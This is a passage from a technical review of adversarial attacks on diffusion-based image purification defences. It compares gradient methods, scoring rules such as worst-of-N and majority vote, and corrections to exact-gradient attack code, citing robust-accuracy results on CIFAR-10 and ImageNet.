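That is still enough to fool an ordinary classifier on most images. For each image, Liu and Wei found the smallest change that fooled the classifier without any purifier. They then counted the images that would survive the shrunken attack, which gave a predicted robust accuracy of 26.0%, compared with a measured 23.7%. For deterministic denoising, the prediction was 10.6% and the measurement was 10.9%. The method was less accurate for a purifier that skipped the initial noise, where the prediction was 40.9% and the measurement was 34.9%.

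Nearly all the shrinking happens during denoising. The score network moves nearby images towards each other, most strongly in directions where real images vary little. In the Gaussian example that Nie and colleagues used to test their gradients, shrinking is also stronger when the data vary less. Denoising therefore greatly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but mostly preserves those that resemble natural variation.

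Deterministic denoising had a compression rate of 0.281, so it shrinks the attacker's change less than random denoising does, and it was 13 points less robust when the attacker knew the noise. Random denoising's small lead under exact gradients may therefore come from stronger shrinking and have little to do with the attacker not knowing which noise was drawn.

### Improving the purifier and adding randomness

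If purification and randomness protect images in different ways, developers can try to improve each separately. The Sun Yat-Sen team used a method they call adversarial denoising diffusion training, which trains the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes, much as *ADBM* does.

The method alternates between two steps. It first adds noise to a training image, denoises it in one step, and uses a fixed classifier's gradient to find a change that increases the classification error. After five rounds of refining that change, it trains the diffusion model to recover the clean image from:

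x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · [√(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · ε_adv]

Here ε is Gaussian noise, ε_adv is the adversarial change, and λ, which is at most 0.3, sets the proportions in which they are mixed. Diffusion models are trained on Gaussian noise, so the method first draws Gaussian values and rearranges them to match the ranking of the values in the adversarial change. The largest adversarial value is replaced by the largest Gaussian value, and so on.

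This training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76% under the attack with 200 updates and 20 gradients per update, and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the noise, so the training had improved the purification itself. The same amount of extra training on clean images gave no improvement for the smaller diffusion network.

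However, the gain depends on the attack. Under the team's corrected version of AutoAttack, DiffPure improved only from 56.25% to 58.20%. On ImageNet, the gain under the larger PGD attack was half a percentage point.

The team also made DiffPure more random by adding a random correction to its denoising. Robust accuracy under the smaller PGD attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. More randomness makes the gradients vary more, so the attack, which used only ten gradients per update, may simply have become less accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase would remain under a larger attack.

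### A guarantee for votes

Randomness can also provide a mathematical guarantee, but only if the defence classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the commonest label. This method is called randomised smoothing. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, its prediction is provably robust within some ℓ2 distance if one label has a probability above 0.5. The standard formula for that distance is:

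R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the commonest label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the proportions of the labels can't change by more than a certain amount.

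Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, so developers put a denoiser in front of them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. It reports better guarantees than any earlier certified defence for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet.

DiffPure uses similar components, but this guarantee doesn't apply to it, partly because it purifies the image only once. If the correct label has a probability of 0.6, a vote over enough copies will almost always return it, but a single purification will give the wrong label 40% of the time.

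The guarantee is also limited to changes much smaller than the usual tests allow. An attack within the 8/255 limit can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the guaranteed 0.5. DiffPure's initial noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that noise level, guaranteeing that a vote over its outputs withstands every change within 8/255 would require the defence to be right on all but about one run in 10²⁴, which nobody could check by sampling.

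*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that adaptive methods, including guided purifiers such as GDMP, are hard to analyse rigorously. The basic proof assumes that the image affects the result only through its noisy copy, but GDMP keeps using the image itself to guide denoising.

Smoothing doesn't rely on keeping the random draw secret. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes an earlier random purifier, points out that averaging over all the purifier's draws gives a deterministic classifier. An attacker can estimate that average as accurately as computing power allows. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* similarly says that averaging over the noise may smooth out the loss, but the noise alone does not. The provable result therefore doesn't directly support the claim that one secret draw protects one purification.

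### The limits of random processing

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) also give a general reason to doubt that random processing can protect a classifier without much drawback. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, they hold that the noise added by diffusion purifiers improves robustness by making the model less invariant, so its output depends more on the random draw, but that denoising restores the invariance and so undermines the benefit.

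Randomness can protect the classifier only if different noise draws behave differently under attack, but the defender also needs the right label on nearly every draw. A perfect denoiser would return the same image whatever the noise, so not knowing the draw would not hinder the attacker.

The drawbacks of extra randomness fit this view. DiffPure lost four points of accuracy with the random correction, and Nie and colleagues found that randomly varying the amount of noise improved robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The random resizing defence that Athalye and colleagues broke is a more extreme case, because its outputs varied but its draws shared the same weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly concludes from another defence that randomness rarely helps unless it is a principled part of the design.

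DiffPure's denoising is far from invariant, though. In Liu and Wei's tests, different draws produced visibly different images that the classifier mostly still labelled correctly, and attacks designed for one draw rarely worked on another. So a purifier can give the right label on most draws without having the same weakness on all of them. The attack on DiffPure in *ADBM* also gained nothing from a larger budget, which is some evidence that no easily found change fools most draws on the surviving images. But neither known-noise study rules out that a better search could find one.

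## 2024: Counting success when every purification is different

A random purifier like DiffPure gives a different result on each run, so an attacked image fools the defence only with some probability. Most evaluators purified each attacked image once and recorded the result. In 2024, some began to purify each image ten times and count the attack as successful if any run produced an error. This rule can lower DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 20 points, even with the same gradients and the same attack.

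### Four ways to score one image

Suppose an evaluator purifies an attacked image ten times, and the classifier labels eight of the results correctly. There are four common ways to score this image:

- Single evaluation looks at one purification. The image has an 80% chance of counting as robust, depending on which of the ten the evaluator happens to draw.
- Average accuracy is the share of correct labels, so the image scores 0.8.
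- Worst-of-N scoring counts the image as broken if any of the N purifications fails. With N = 10, it scores 0.
- Majority vote takes the commonest label as the defence's answer. That label is correct, so the image scores 1.

If the runs are independent, an image survives N purifications with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The table shows the image's expected score in per cent for several values of p. For simplicity, the vote fails only if more than half of the ten labels are wrong.

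| Chance of error per run (p) | Single evaluation or average | Worst-of-10 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 34.9 | 99.99 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 0.6 | 83.4 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.01 | 36.7 |

At p = 0.4, the defence is right 60% of the time, but worst-of-10 scoring counts the image as broken more than 99% of the time. A vote is wrong about 17% of the time. Voting makes things worse once p exceeds 0.5, because the most common label is then usually wrong.

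Single evaluation, which purifies each image once, has the same expected value as average accuracy. It is an unbiased estimate of how often the defence withstands one attempt per image, and over 512 images the random errors largely cancel. Kassis and colleagues call it statistically invalid because one purification isn't enough to determine an image's true chance of fooling the defence. That is correct for an individual image, but the overall score is misleading only as an estimate of how often the defence withstands several attempts per image.

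An evaluator can't work out the worst-of-10 score from the average. If half the images always fool the defence and the other half never do, both scores are 50%. If every image fools it half the time, the average is still 50% but the worst-of-10 score is about 0.1%.

### Attackers who keep trying

The argument for worst-of-N scoring comes from Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between attempts and needs to see only the label returned. They call this advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

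A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an attack doesn't help the attacker. A random classifier that is right with probability 0.9 on each attempt is right on all ten attempts only 35% of the time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that a random defence is always weaker against an attacker who can retry than the same defence with its random draw fixed in advance.

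They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew when each attempt used fresh noise, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed the same when the noise was fixed. As they describe it, the experiment involved no adversarial changes, so even unaltered images produced errors if someone submitted them often enough.

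Lucas and colleagues also argue that defenders would lose little by giving up randomness. They attacked DiffPure with the PGD variant from AutoAttack and measured 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with a fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and three seeds matched fresh noise. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

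The evidence for this is weak. DiffPure classifies only about 89% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 88% has barely affected it. Lucas and colleagues also say that DiffPure's only randomness is the initial noise, but the denoising adds new noise at every step. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gave attackers all the noise values and exact gradients, robust accuracy fell to 16.80%.

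Fixing the seed stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same image, but an attacker who learns the seed can design an image for the noise it produces. A defender could instead generate the noise from the image and a secret key, so that identical images always get identical results. The attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel slightly.

### Choosing which draws to attack

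In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) adopted worst-of-N scoring and combined it with a new attack. They argue that EOT, the usual attack on random defences, has a basic flaw. It averages the gradients from several draws, which works well if one change can fool most of them. If different draws need different changes, their gradients partly cancel, and the attack may settle on a compromise that fools few of them. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma.

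In the earlier example of four equally likely groups of draws, each with its own adversarial change, an attack on the average loss might move the image a little towards all four changes and fool none of the groups. An attack aimed at just one group would succeed 25% of the time. EOT can miss this better attack because it maximises the average loss rather than the share of draws that the image fools.

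Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups. If the best changes for the groups are far enough apart, an attack on the average loss does worse than an attack on either group alone. The proof assumes that each group's loss has a single smooth peak, which isn't true of real networks, so it shows how EOT can fail but not that it fails against DiffPure.

Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to find the largest set of draws that one change can fool, and concentrates on those. Each update works as follows:

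1. Purify and classify the current image ten times. For each run i, record the loss Lᵢ and its gradient gᵢ with respect to the purified image. This requires backpropagation through the classifier only, which is cheap.
2. Look for a single shift Δ of the purified images that would fool as many of the ten runs as possible. The attack estimates the effect of a shift on run i as Lᵢ + Δ·gᵢ, and converts the result to a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1 with an increasing function σ.
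3. Average the ten gradients using these weights, so that runs the shared change can't fool count for little.
4. Choose the run whose own attack direction would also work best on the others, and backpropagate the weighted average through that run's purification.
5. Mix the result with the gradient from earlier updates, and use it to change the image.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are:

Δ* = argmax Σ σ(Lᵢ + Δ·gᵢ), with qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + Δ*·gᵢ)

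gradient ≈ Jᵀ · (1/N) Σ qᵢgᵢ

where J is the derivative of the chosen purification. The weights come from an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method that alternates between guessing which group each item belongs to and improving the solution for those groups.

Wang and colleagues call step 4 gradient grafting. It saves time because the attacker backpropagates through the purifier once per update, using one representative draw, instead of ten times. It also introduces an error, since J differs from one draw to another. Wang and colleagues found that using each run's own derivative would lower DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points but take about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's derivative altogether, as BPDA does, weakened the attack and raised average accuracy by 27 points.

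DiffHammer can't overcome the real protection that randomness gives, but it may bring the attacker closer to the best available image.

### What DiffHammer measured

Wang and colleagues ran each attack for up to 150 updates, in three restarts of 50, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They used the larger classifier and ten purifications per evaluation. At the 8/255 limit, they reported these accuracies in per cent:

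| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst-of-10 | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 93.26 | 83.79 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 | 80.57 | 51.95 |
| DiffAttack | 57.60 | 33.79 | 52.83 | 37.70 |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73 | 31.05 | 49.41 | 36.91 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 41.64 | 27.54 |

DiffHammer was the strongest attack on both defences. Against DiffPure, it reached 90% of the best result after 20 updates for average accuracy and 17 for worst-of-10. PGD needed 112 updates to reach 90% on worst-of-10 and never did on average accuracy. Against GDMP, DiffHammer needed 17 updates for average accuracy and 13 for worst-of-10, while PGD did not reach 90% on either measure.

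DiffHammer's advantage over PGD varied with the test. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 38.36% at the 4/255 limit, compared with 54.30% for PGD. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, DiffHammer reduced it to 74.49% and PGD to 78.38%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ℓ2 limit makes it easier to exploit weaknesses that all the draws share, because the attacker can change particular pixels more.

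Wang and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence for the gradient dilemma. Gradients from draws that DiffHammer selected pointed in clearly different directions from gradients from draws it rejected. They also tested attacks designed to fool classifiers the attacker has never seen, treating each random draw as a separate classifier. Two of these attacks reduce the variation between gradients, and they left DiffPure with 50.55% and 59.12% average accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that these two attacks did poorly because they tried to fool every draw, including those that no shared change can fool.

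But two other attacks of this type did almost as well as DiffHammer without selecting any draws. DMI, which randomly transforms the image during the attack, left 45.64%, and TMI, which smooths the gradient, left 45.04%. Both beat ordinary PGD by about seven points. So selection may help, but it isn't the only way to improve on this PGD baseline.

The baseline was weaker than some earlier attacks. With exact gradients and at least 200 updates, ordinary PGD had already reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 44.5% to 46.2% under single evaluation. DiffHammer's average of 42.54% is only a few points lower, so its main advantage over an EOT attack with ample compute may be that it needs much less. On GDMP, DiffHammer's average of 41.64% was well above the 22% to 24% in *ADBM* and Lee and Kim's study, so it wasn't the strongest possible attack on that defence.

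These comparisons are rough because the defences differ. Wang and colleagues' version of DiffPure used 20 denoising steps instead of 100, and their attacks took gradients from a ten-step surrogate, using code that other researchers later found to be faulty. They also reported each image's lowest score during the attack, which tends to lower both the average and the worst-of-10 figure.

Wang and colleagues also placed purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. A classifier trained with AWP had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, and because it is deterministic, it would score the same under all four rules. Adding DiffPure lowered its average accuracy to between 51.75% and 53.65%, depending on the attack, and its worst-of-10 accuracy to about 35%. Purification therefore weakened this classifier even against an attacker with only one attempt.

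### How much the scoring rule changes

The table also shows how much DiffPure's score depends on how success is counted. Under the same PGD attack, its average accuracy was 52.73%, but its worst-of-10 accuracy was 31.05%. BPDA, which most researchers consider too weak for testing diffusion purifiers, reduced its worst-of-10 accuracy to 36.72%. That is lower than any single-evaluation score from 2023 and 2024 that used exact gradients, so a reader who didn't check the scoring would conclude that BPDA was the stronger attack.

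The stricter rule can also hide the effect of better gradients. Wang and colleagues measured 58.61% average accuracy with the adjoint method, the source of DiffPure's original scores, which is about six points higher than with their PGD attack. By the worst-of-10 rule, the two attacks were almost equal, at 32.03% and 31.05%. An image with p = 0.3 fails at least once in ten runs 97% of the time, so increasing p to 0.6 hardly affects its worst-of-10 score.

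This happens because many images have intermediate values of p. Depending on the defence, between 32.6% and 46.3% of attacked images fooled it on some of the ten runs but not all. Wang and colleagues calculated that a single evaluation would misstate DiffPure's robustness against ten attempts by 17.9 points.

To correct for this, an evaluator needs at least as many purifications as the attacker has attempts. Wang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate of survival over M attempts exists with fewer than M runs. With N runs, of which n fail, the best unbiased estimate is:

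C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible selections of M runs that contain no failure. If two of ten runs fail, the estimated chance of surviving five attempts is 10/45, or 22%. Simply raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is too optimistic.

### A disputed rule with 20 purifications

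According to Kassis and colleagues, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested each final image on 20 purifications and counted the attack as successful if the defence failed on any of them. Under that rule, an image that fools the defence 10% of the time would count as a successful attack 88% of the time.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* mentions 20 evaluations only in its correction to AutoAttack, which uses them to select the candidate image with the lowest accuracy. It does not say that one failure in 20 counts as a success for the attacker. Elsewhere it states that a diffusion purifier, unlike randomised smoothing, makes its final prediction from a single draw.

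Its results also fit single evaluation better. If one failure in 20 had been enough, its PGD score for DiffPure would probably have been much lower than 55.96%, since Wang and colleagues' PGD attack left only 31.05% when one failure in ten was enough. The released code could show which rule was used, but on the published description, the 55.96% should not serve as a baseline for any-of-20 scores, because part of the drop would come from stricter counting rather than from the newer attack.

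### When worst-of-N scoring is appropriate

Worst-of-N scoring is appropriate when an attacker can easily try many times and needs only one success. Kassis and colleagues give the examples of spam, phishing and illegal images, where a filter may keep no record of earlier attempts. Someone trying to get a banned image past an upload filter could submit it hundreds of times.

With unlimited attempts, though, worst-of-N accuracy can't distinguish good random defences from bad ones. Any image with p above zero eventually gets through, so the score approaches zero as N grows, and the choice of N = 10 is arbitrary. Average accuracy may be more useful even for spam, because a spammer who sends a message to 1,000 people usually cares how many copies arrive, which is about 100 if p is 0.1.

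Wang and colleagues justify the rule with a different example, face-recognition login, where a user may have five attempts. Worst-of-N scoring is still appropriate there, but N should be the number of attempts the system allows. An image with p = 0.1 is classified correctly in all of five attempts 59% of the time, and in all of ten 35% of the time. Logging in as someone else also requires a particular wrong label. These tests count any wrong label as a success, so they overstate the risk to a login system, at least for the same value of p.

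Kassis and colleagues say that single evaluation overstates robustness and that worst-of-N scoring understates it. They recommend that the defence itself take a majority vote over several purifications. Voting makes resubmission less useful when p, the chance that a single run errs, is below 0.5, because the vote then errs less often than a single run. At p = 0.4, the chance of error falls from 40% with one purification to 17% with ten and under 2% with 100. Wang and colleagues note that voting takes much more computation and makes the defence behave more like a deterministic one, which may reduce the benefit of randomness.

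### The baseline for unattacked images

The classifier also mislabels some unaltered images after some purifications, so the attack isn't necessarily the cause of a low worst-of-10 score. A fair comparison requires the worst-of-10 accuracy on unaltered images.

Wang and colleagues report that, without any attack, DiffPure's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.98%, but its worst-of-10 accuracy was 76.56%. The stricter rule alone therefore lowers accuracy by about 14 points. If every image had the same chance of error, the worst-of-10 accuracy would have been only 39%, so most of the errors must come from a minority of difficult images.

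The baseline is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. DiffPure averaged 53.18% accuracy on unaltered images, and its worst-of-10 accuracy was 26.52%. DiffHammer reduced this to 4.69% at the 4/255 limit, but DiffPure had already misclassified nearly three-quarters of the images at least once without an attack. On ImageNette, DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy without an attack was 95.31%, so the attack caused almost all of the drop to the low scores there.

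DiffHammer's effect on CIFAR-10 is similar under both rules when each result is compared with clean accuracy under the same rule. The attack lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by 48 points and its worst-of-10 accuracy by 54. Comparing the worst-of-10 accuracy under attack, 22.66%, with the usual clean accuracy of about 91% would suggest a fall of 68 points.

This mistake is easy to make with other studies too. Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.06% for DiffPure beside their worst-of-10 results. This appears to be the accuracy for a single purification, since it is close to the usual figure for one and 12.5 points above Wang and colleagues' worst-of-10 baseline. If so, it isn't comparable with the attacked scores next to it.

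### Checking at every update

Wang and colleagues' baseline still isn't a perfect match, because attacked images were purified many more times than unaltered ones. DiffHammer purifies the image ten times at every update and uses the results both to score the current image and to calculate the next change, so the evaluation adds almost no computation. But the published algorithm returns the lowest score from any update, and over 150 updates an image is purified up to 1,500 times.

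This makes the defence much more likely to fail by chance. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the defence misclassifies the image 1% of the time. It would classify the image correctly in all ten purifications of one set 90% of the time, but almost never in all 1,500. Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, it would classify all 1,500 correctly only 22% of the time. The evaluator would count any failure as a successful attack, even though the attacker had only submitted the image repeatedly.

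Average accuracy has a milder version of the same problem. If an image's true error rate is 10% at every update, the chance that at least one of the 150 updates will have four or more errors out of ten is roughly 85%. Choosing the lowest average would then give the image a score of 60% or less, instead of 90%.

Wang and colleagues say that the method leaks no information because every check uses new random draws. Each check is therefore fair, but choosing the lowest of 150 fair scores still gives a biased result. The real bias is probably smaller than in these examples, because the attack stops early on images that already fail at least half the time, and the defence may almost never get many of the others wrong. To avoid the bias, an evaluator could use the checks during the attack only to choose the best image, then score that image on ten new purifications. Unaltered images would need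 the same ten-purification test.

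## 2025: Errors found in the exact-gradient code

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if rerunning a denoising step reproduces the original step precisely. *DiffBreak* (Kassis et al., NeurIPS 2025) argues that earlier attack code often failed to reproduce the steps and so made purifiers look more robust than they are. It lists five faults and provides corrected code, called DiffGrad. The corrections matter most for purifiers that use guidance. For DiffPure, earlier attacks had already lowered robust accuracy about as far as DiffGrad does under single evaluation.

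### The five faults

To measure most of the faults, Kassis and colleagues purified one CIFAR-10 image, computed the gradient with and without the correction, and compared the two:

relative error = ‖correct gradient − faulty gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

| Fault | Measured effect | Evidence that earlier attacks had it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging too few gradients | Variation levels off at about 64 gradients | Their published settings, mostly 10 to 20 |
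| Rounding the time differently on the two passes | Relative error of about 100% at t* = 0.1 | An inference from the software library they probably used |
| Not replaying the same noise | No separate measurement | An inference from how standard checkpointing works |
| Leaving out the guidance | Relative error above 10,000 at t* = 0.036 | A general statement about all earlier code |
| Mixing fine forward steps with coarse backward steps | Relative error of about 100% | A reading of DiffHammer's code |

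Averaging too few gradients is more a computational limit than a coding error. Earlier attacks averaged few partly because AutoAttack runs the purifications one after another. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for each number of runs and measured how far apart the 20 results were. The spread fell steeply at first and changed little after about 64 runs. In theory, the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so it keeps shrinking as runs are added, and averaging 64 gradients leaves about 40% of the spread left by averaging ten.

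DiffGrad purifies many copies in parallel. On one 40 GB graphics card, a single gradient took about 17 seconds and a batch of 128 took about 53 seconds, 41 times faster than computing them one by one. It isn't clear how much the extra gradients help a long attack, since random errors also partly cancel across updates. When *ADBM* doubled the number of gradients per update from 20 to 40 in an attack with 200 updates, DiffPure's robust accuracy hardly changed.

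The rounding fault involves torchsde, the library Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure. torchsde stores the current time as a PyTorch tensor, normally a 32-bit number, and counts down from t* by repeatedly subtracting the step length. If the checkpointing code counts down with Python's 64-bit numbers, the two times gradually diverge, and the rerun gives the score network a slightly different time than in the original run.

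Kassis and colleagues tested this for values of t* from 0.005 to 0.1. The relative error was above 90% from t* = 0.03 onwards and reached 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. They conclude that the faulty gradient is almost at right angles to the correct one, but relative error doesn't measure direction. The error is 100% if the faulty gradient is zero, and also if it points in the right direction but is twice the correct length. PGD ignores the length of the gradient, so the angle between the two gradients would have been more informative.

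The size of this error is surprising too, because over 100 steps the two times should differ by less than a millionth. Kassis and colleagues also found small numerical differences from cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that may use different routines for the same calculation on the two passes, but these changed the gradient by only 0.007%. If tiny numerical differences were enough to ruin the gradient, the cuDNN differences should have changed it more. The rounding fault may therefore change something discrete, such as the number of steps in the countdown, but Kassis and colleagues attribute the error only to accumulated rounding.

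The noise fault doesn't affect DiffPure if the attacker stores the image at every step, because the derivative then doesn't depend on the noise. The same is true of GDMP with mean squared error guidance, which is linear in the images and so has a constant derivative. On ImageNet, however, GDMP uses SSIM guidance, which is not linear. Its derivative depends on the noise, so a rerun with new draws gives the wrong gradient. DiffGrad avoids this by regenerating the original draws from a stored random seed.

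The guidance fault is easiest to see from a guided denoising step:

x(t − Δ) = [ordinary denoising step] − s · β · ∇D(x(t), x)

D is the distance between the partly cleaned image and the input x, its gradient is taken with respect to x(t), and s sets the strength of the guidance. The input now affects the result in two ways, through the noisy image where denoising starts and through the guidance at every step. The full gradient has to include both:

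∇ₓL = √α(t*) · a(t*) + Σₜ Gₜᵀ a(t − Δ)

where a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t, as before, and Gₜ is the derivative of the guidance at that step with respect to x. Basic checkpointing computes only the first term. It may also get that term wrong, because the guidance is itself a gradient, and differentiating it requires second derivatives that the software doesn't track by default.

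Suppose each step simply moved the image 5% closer to the input. After 36 steps, 84% of the output's dependence on the input would come through the guidance and 16% through the starting image.

The fifth fault is specific to DiffHammer, the attack that concentrates on draws with a shared weakness. Wang and colleagues meant to use surrogate gradients, which are exact for a shorter purifier if the attacker runs that purifier both forwards and backwards. Kassis and colleagues read the code in May 2025 and reported that the code instead ran the longer purifier forwards and stored the images. On the backward pass, it took derivatives of steps twice as long but evaluated them at the stored images, so the result was not the gradient of either purifier.

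Kassis and colleagues checked DiffGrad by comparing each image it recomputed with the one from the original run, and found exact matches. This check would detect errors in the timing or the noise, but not a missing guidance term, because leaving out part of a derivative doesn't change the images. They rely on their derivation to rule out that error.

### Did the faults affect DiffPure's scores?

The code shows that DiffHammer used faulty gradients and that earlier attacks did not control for cuDNN differences, though these are negligible. The evidence for the rounding fault is weaker. Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier attacks "likely" relied on torchsde, and they don't name an attack in which they found it.

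Published results suggest that the fault was absent from most of those attacks or had little effect on them. PGD with a nearly useless gradient should leave accuracy high, but attacks using older checkpointing code had already reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 44.5% and 46.2% with the larger classifier.

Results for the smaller classifier also agree closely. With 200 updates and 20 gradients per update, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% using surrogate gradients, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured 48.93% using checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% with DiffGrad. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report 45.69% in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, using separately written checkpointing code. The four scores are within about three points of each other, although they come from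 different code, attack algorithms and sets of test images.

Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, half the usual number, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. They give no error bars and say that calculating them would have taken too much computation. Their 48.05% is therefore compatible with all three other scores, and correcting the code doesn't seem to have changed DiffPure's robust accuracy under single evaluation.

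### Comparisons under the same scoring rule

Kassis and colleagues nevertheless report several large drops. The table compares their results with earlier ones under each scoring rule, on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. (Their low-frequency attack, which uses a different limit, is not included.)

| Scoring rule | Defence | Earlier score (%) | Score with DiffGrad (%) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
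| Single evaluation | DiffPure | 62.11 | 48.05 | Number of updates and gradients, possibly the stopping rule |
| Single evaluation | GDMP | 24.06 | 19.53 | AutoAttack instead of PGD |
| Any of 20 | DiffPure | 56.25 | 30.86 | Probably the scoring rule itself |
| Any of 20 | GDMP | 40.97 | 10.55 | Probably the scoring rule, and AutoAttack instead of PGD |
| Worst-of-10 | DiffPure | 31.05 | 17.19 | AutoAttack instead of PGD, 100 denoising steps instead of 20 |
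| Worst-of-10 | GDMP | 36.91 | 7.03 | AutoAttack instead of PGD |
| Majority of 10 | DiffPure | 43.75 | 39.45 | None |

The Sun Yat-Sen team obtained the 62.11% with checkpointing and the standard AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 14-point drop to errors in that team's gradients. But the team had itself reduced the score to 56.25% by correcting AutoAttack, and to 48.93% by using PGD with a larger budget. Neither change involved new gradient code. Kassis and colleagues also averaged 128 gradients per update, whereas the team's standard setting was ten.

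They made only ten updates and describe this as an advantage for the earlier attacks, some of which made up to 100. But the number of updates is a poor measure of computation. Ten updates with 128 gradients each require 1,280 gradients through a 100-step purifier, or 128,000 backward runs of the network. Lee and Kim's attack computed 4,000 gradients through a 20-step surrogate, or 80,000 backward runs.

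Kassis and colleagues' largest apparent gains are under the any-of-20 rule. They used the same budget as the Sun Yat-Sen team, 20 updates with ten gradients per update, but the team's own scores are probably from single evaluations. For example, the 40.97% quoted for GDMP is identical to the score for ordinary PGD in the team's main results.

If so, the stricter rule could explain most of the fall. DiffPure's 30.86% is about what an older attack might have produced under that rule, since Wang and colleagues' PGD attack left 31.05% when one failure in ten was enough. (This comparison is rough, since Wang and colleagues also checked each image at every update.)

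The worst-of-10 results are more comparable, because both studies check ten purifications throughout the attack and keep the worst result. DiffPure's score fell by 14 points and GDMP's by 30. Better gradients probably explain some of the drop, given the error in DiffHammer's code. But Kassis and colleagues also replaced PGD with their version of AutoAttack and ran DiffPure with its original 100 denoising steps.

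They also varied the number of purifications checked at each update. DiffPure's score was 35.16% with one purification, 17.19% with ten and 17.58% with 128. The 35.16% is not comparable with the 48.05% from single evaluation, because an attack with 100 updates gives the purifier up to 100 chances to fail. The similar scores at ten and 128 suggest that the defence almost never fails on most of the surviving images.

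### Exact gradients and the surrogate

The comparison with surrogate gradients should show what exact gradients add, since the surrogate was already much better than the adjoint method. For single evaluation, Kassis and colleagues list 48.28% for the surrogate and 48.05% for DiffGrad, and describe DiffGrad as slightly stronger. But Lee and Kim reported a mean of 46.84% with a standard deviation of 1.44 points, and 48.28% is the sum of those two numbers. Going by the mean, the surrogate attack was slightly stronger than DiffGrad. Either difference is far too small to mean much, especially since the attack algorithms were different.

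The majority-vote comparison is cleaner. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with the larger classifier, once with surrogate gradients and once with exact gradients, and decided each image's label by majority vote over ten purified copies. Robust accuracy was 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact gradients. They argue that voting makes the comparison more sensitive, because when only one copy is classified, an image can fail by chance even if the defence usually gets it right.

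Kassis and colleagues say this difference proves the advantage of exact gradients "unequivocally". It amounts to 11 images out of 256, and they don't report how many images each attack broke that the other missed. The difference would be strong evidence if both attacks broke nearly the same images and the exact one broke 11 more, but it could be chance if each broke many that the other missed.

*ADBM*'s exact-gradient score was also lower than Lee and Kim's surrogate score, by about five points, with the same classifier and attack budget and under single evaluation. The two comparisons suggest that exact gradients lower DiffPure's robust accuracy by perhaps four or five points compared with a good surrogate. By contrast, replacing the adjoint method with a surrogate lowered it by 27.5 points in Lee and Kim's PGD tests.

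Kassis and colleagues also question whether the surrogate is worth using now. It runs fewer steps but still stores the internal values for every one. Checkpointing needs less memory and has no bias. Attackers can prepare their images in advance, so they may not care much about the extra time checkpointing takes.

### Purifiers that use guidance

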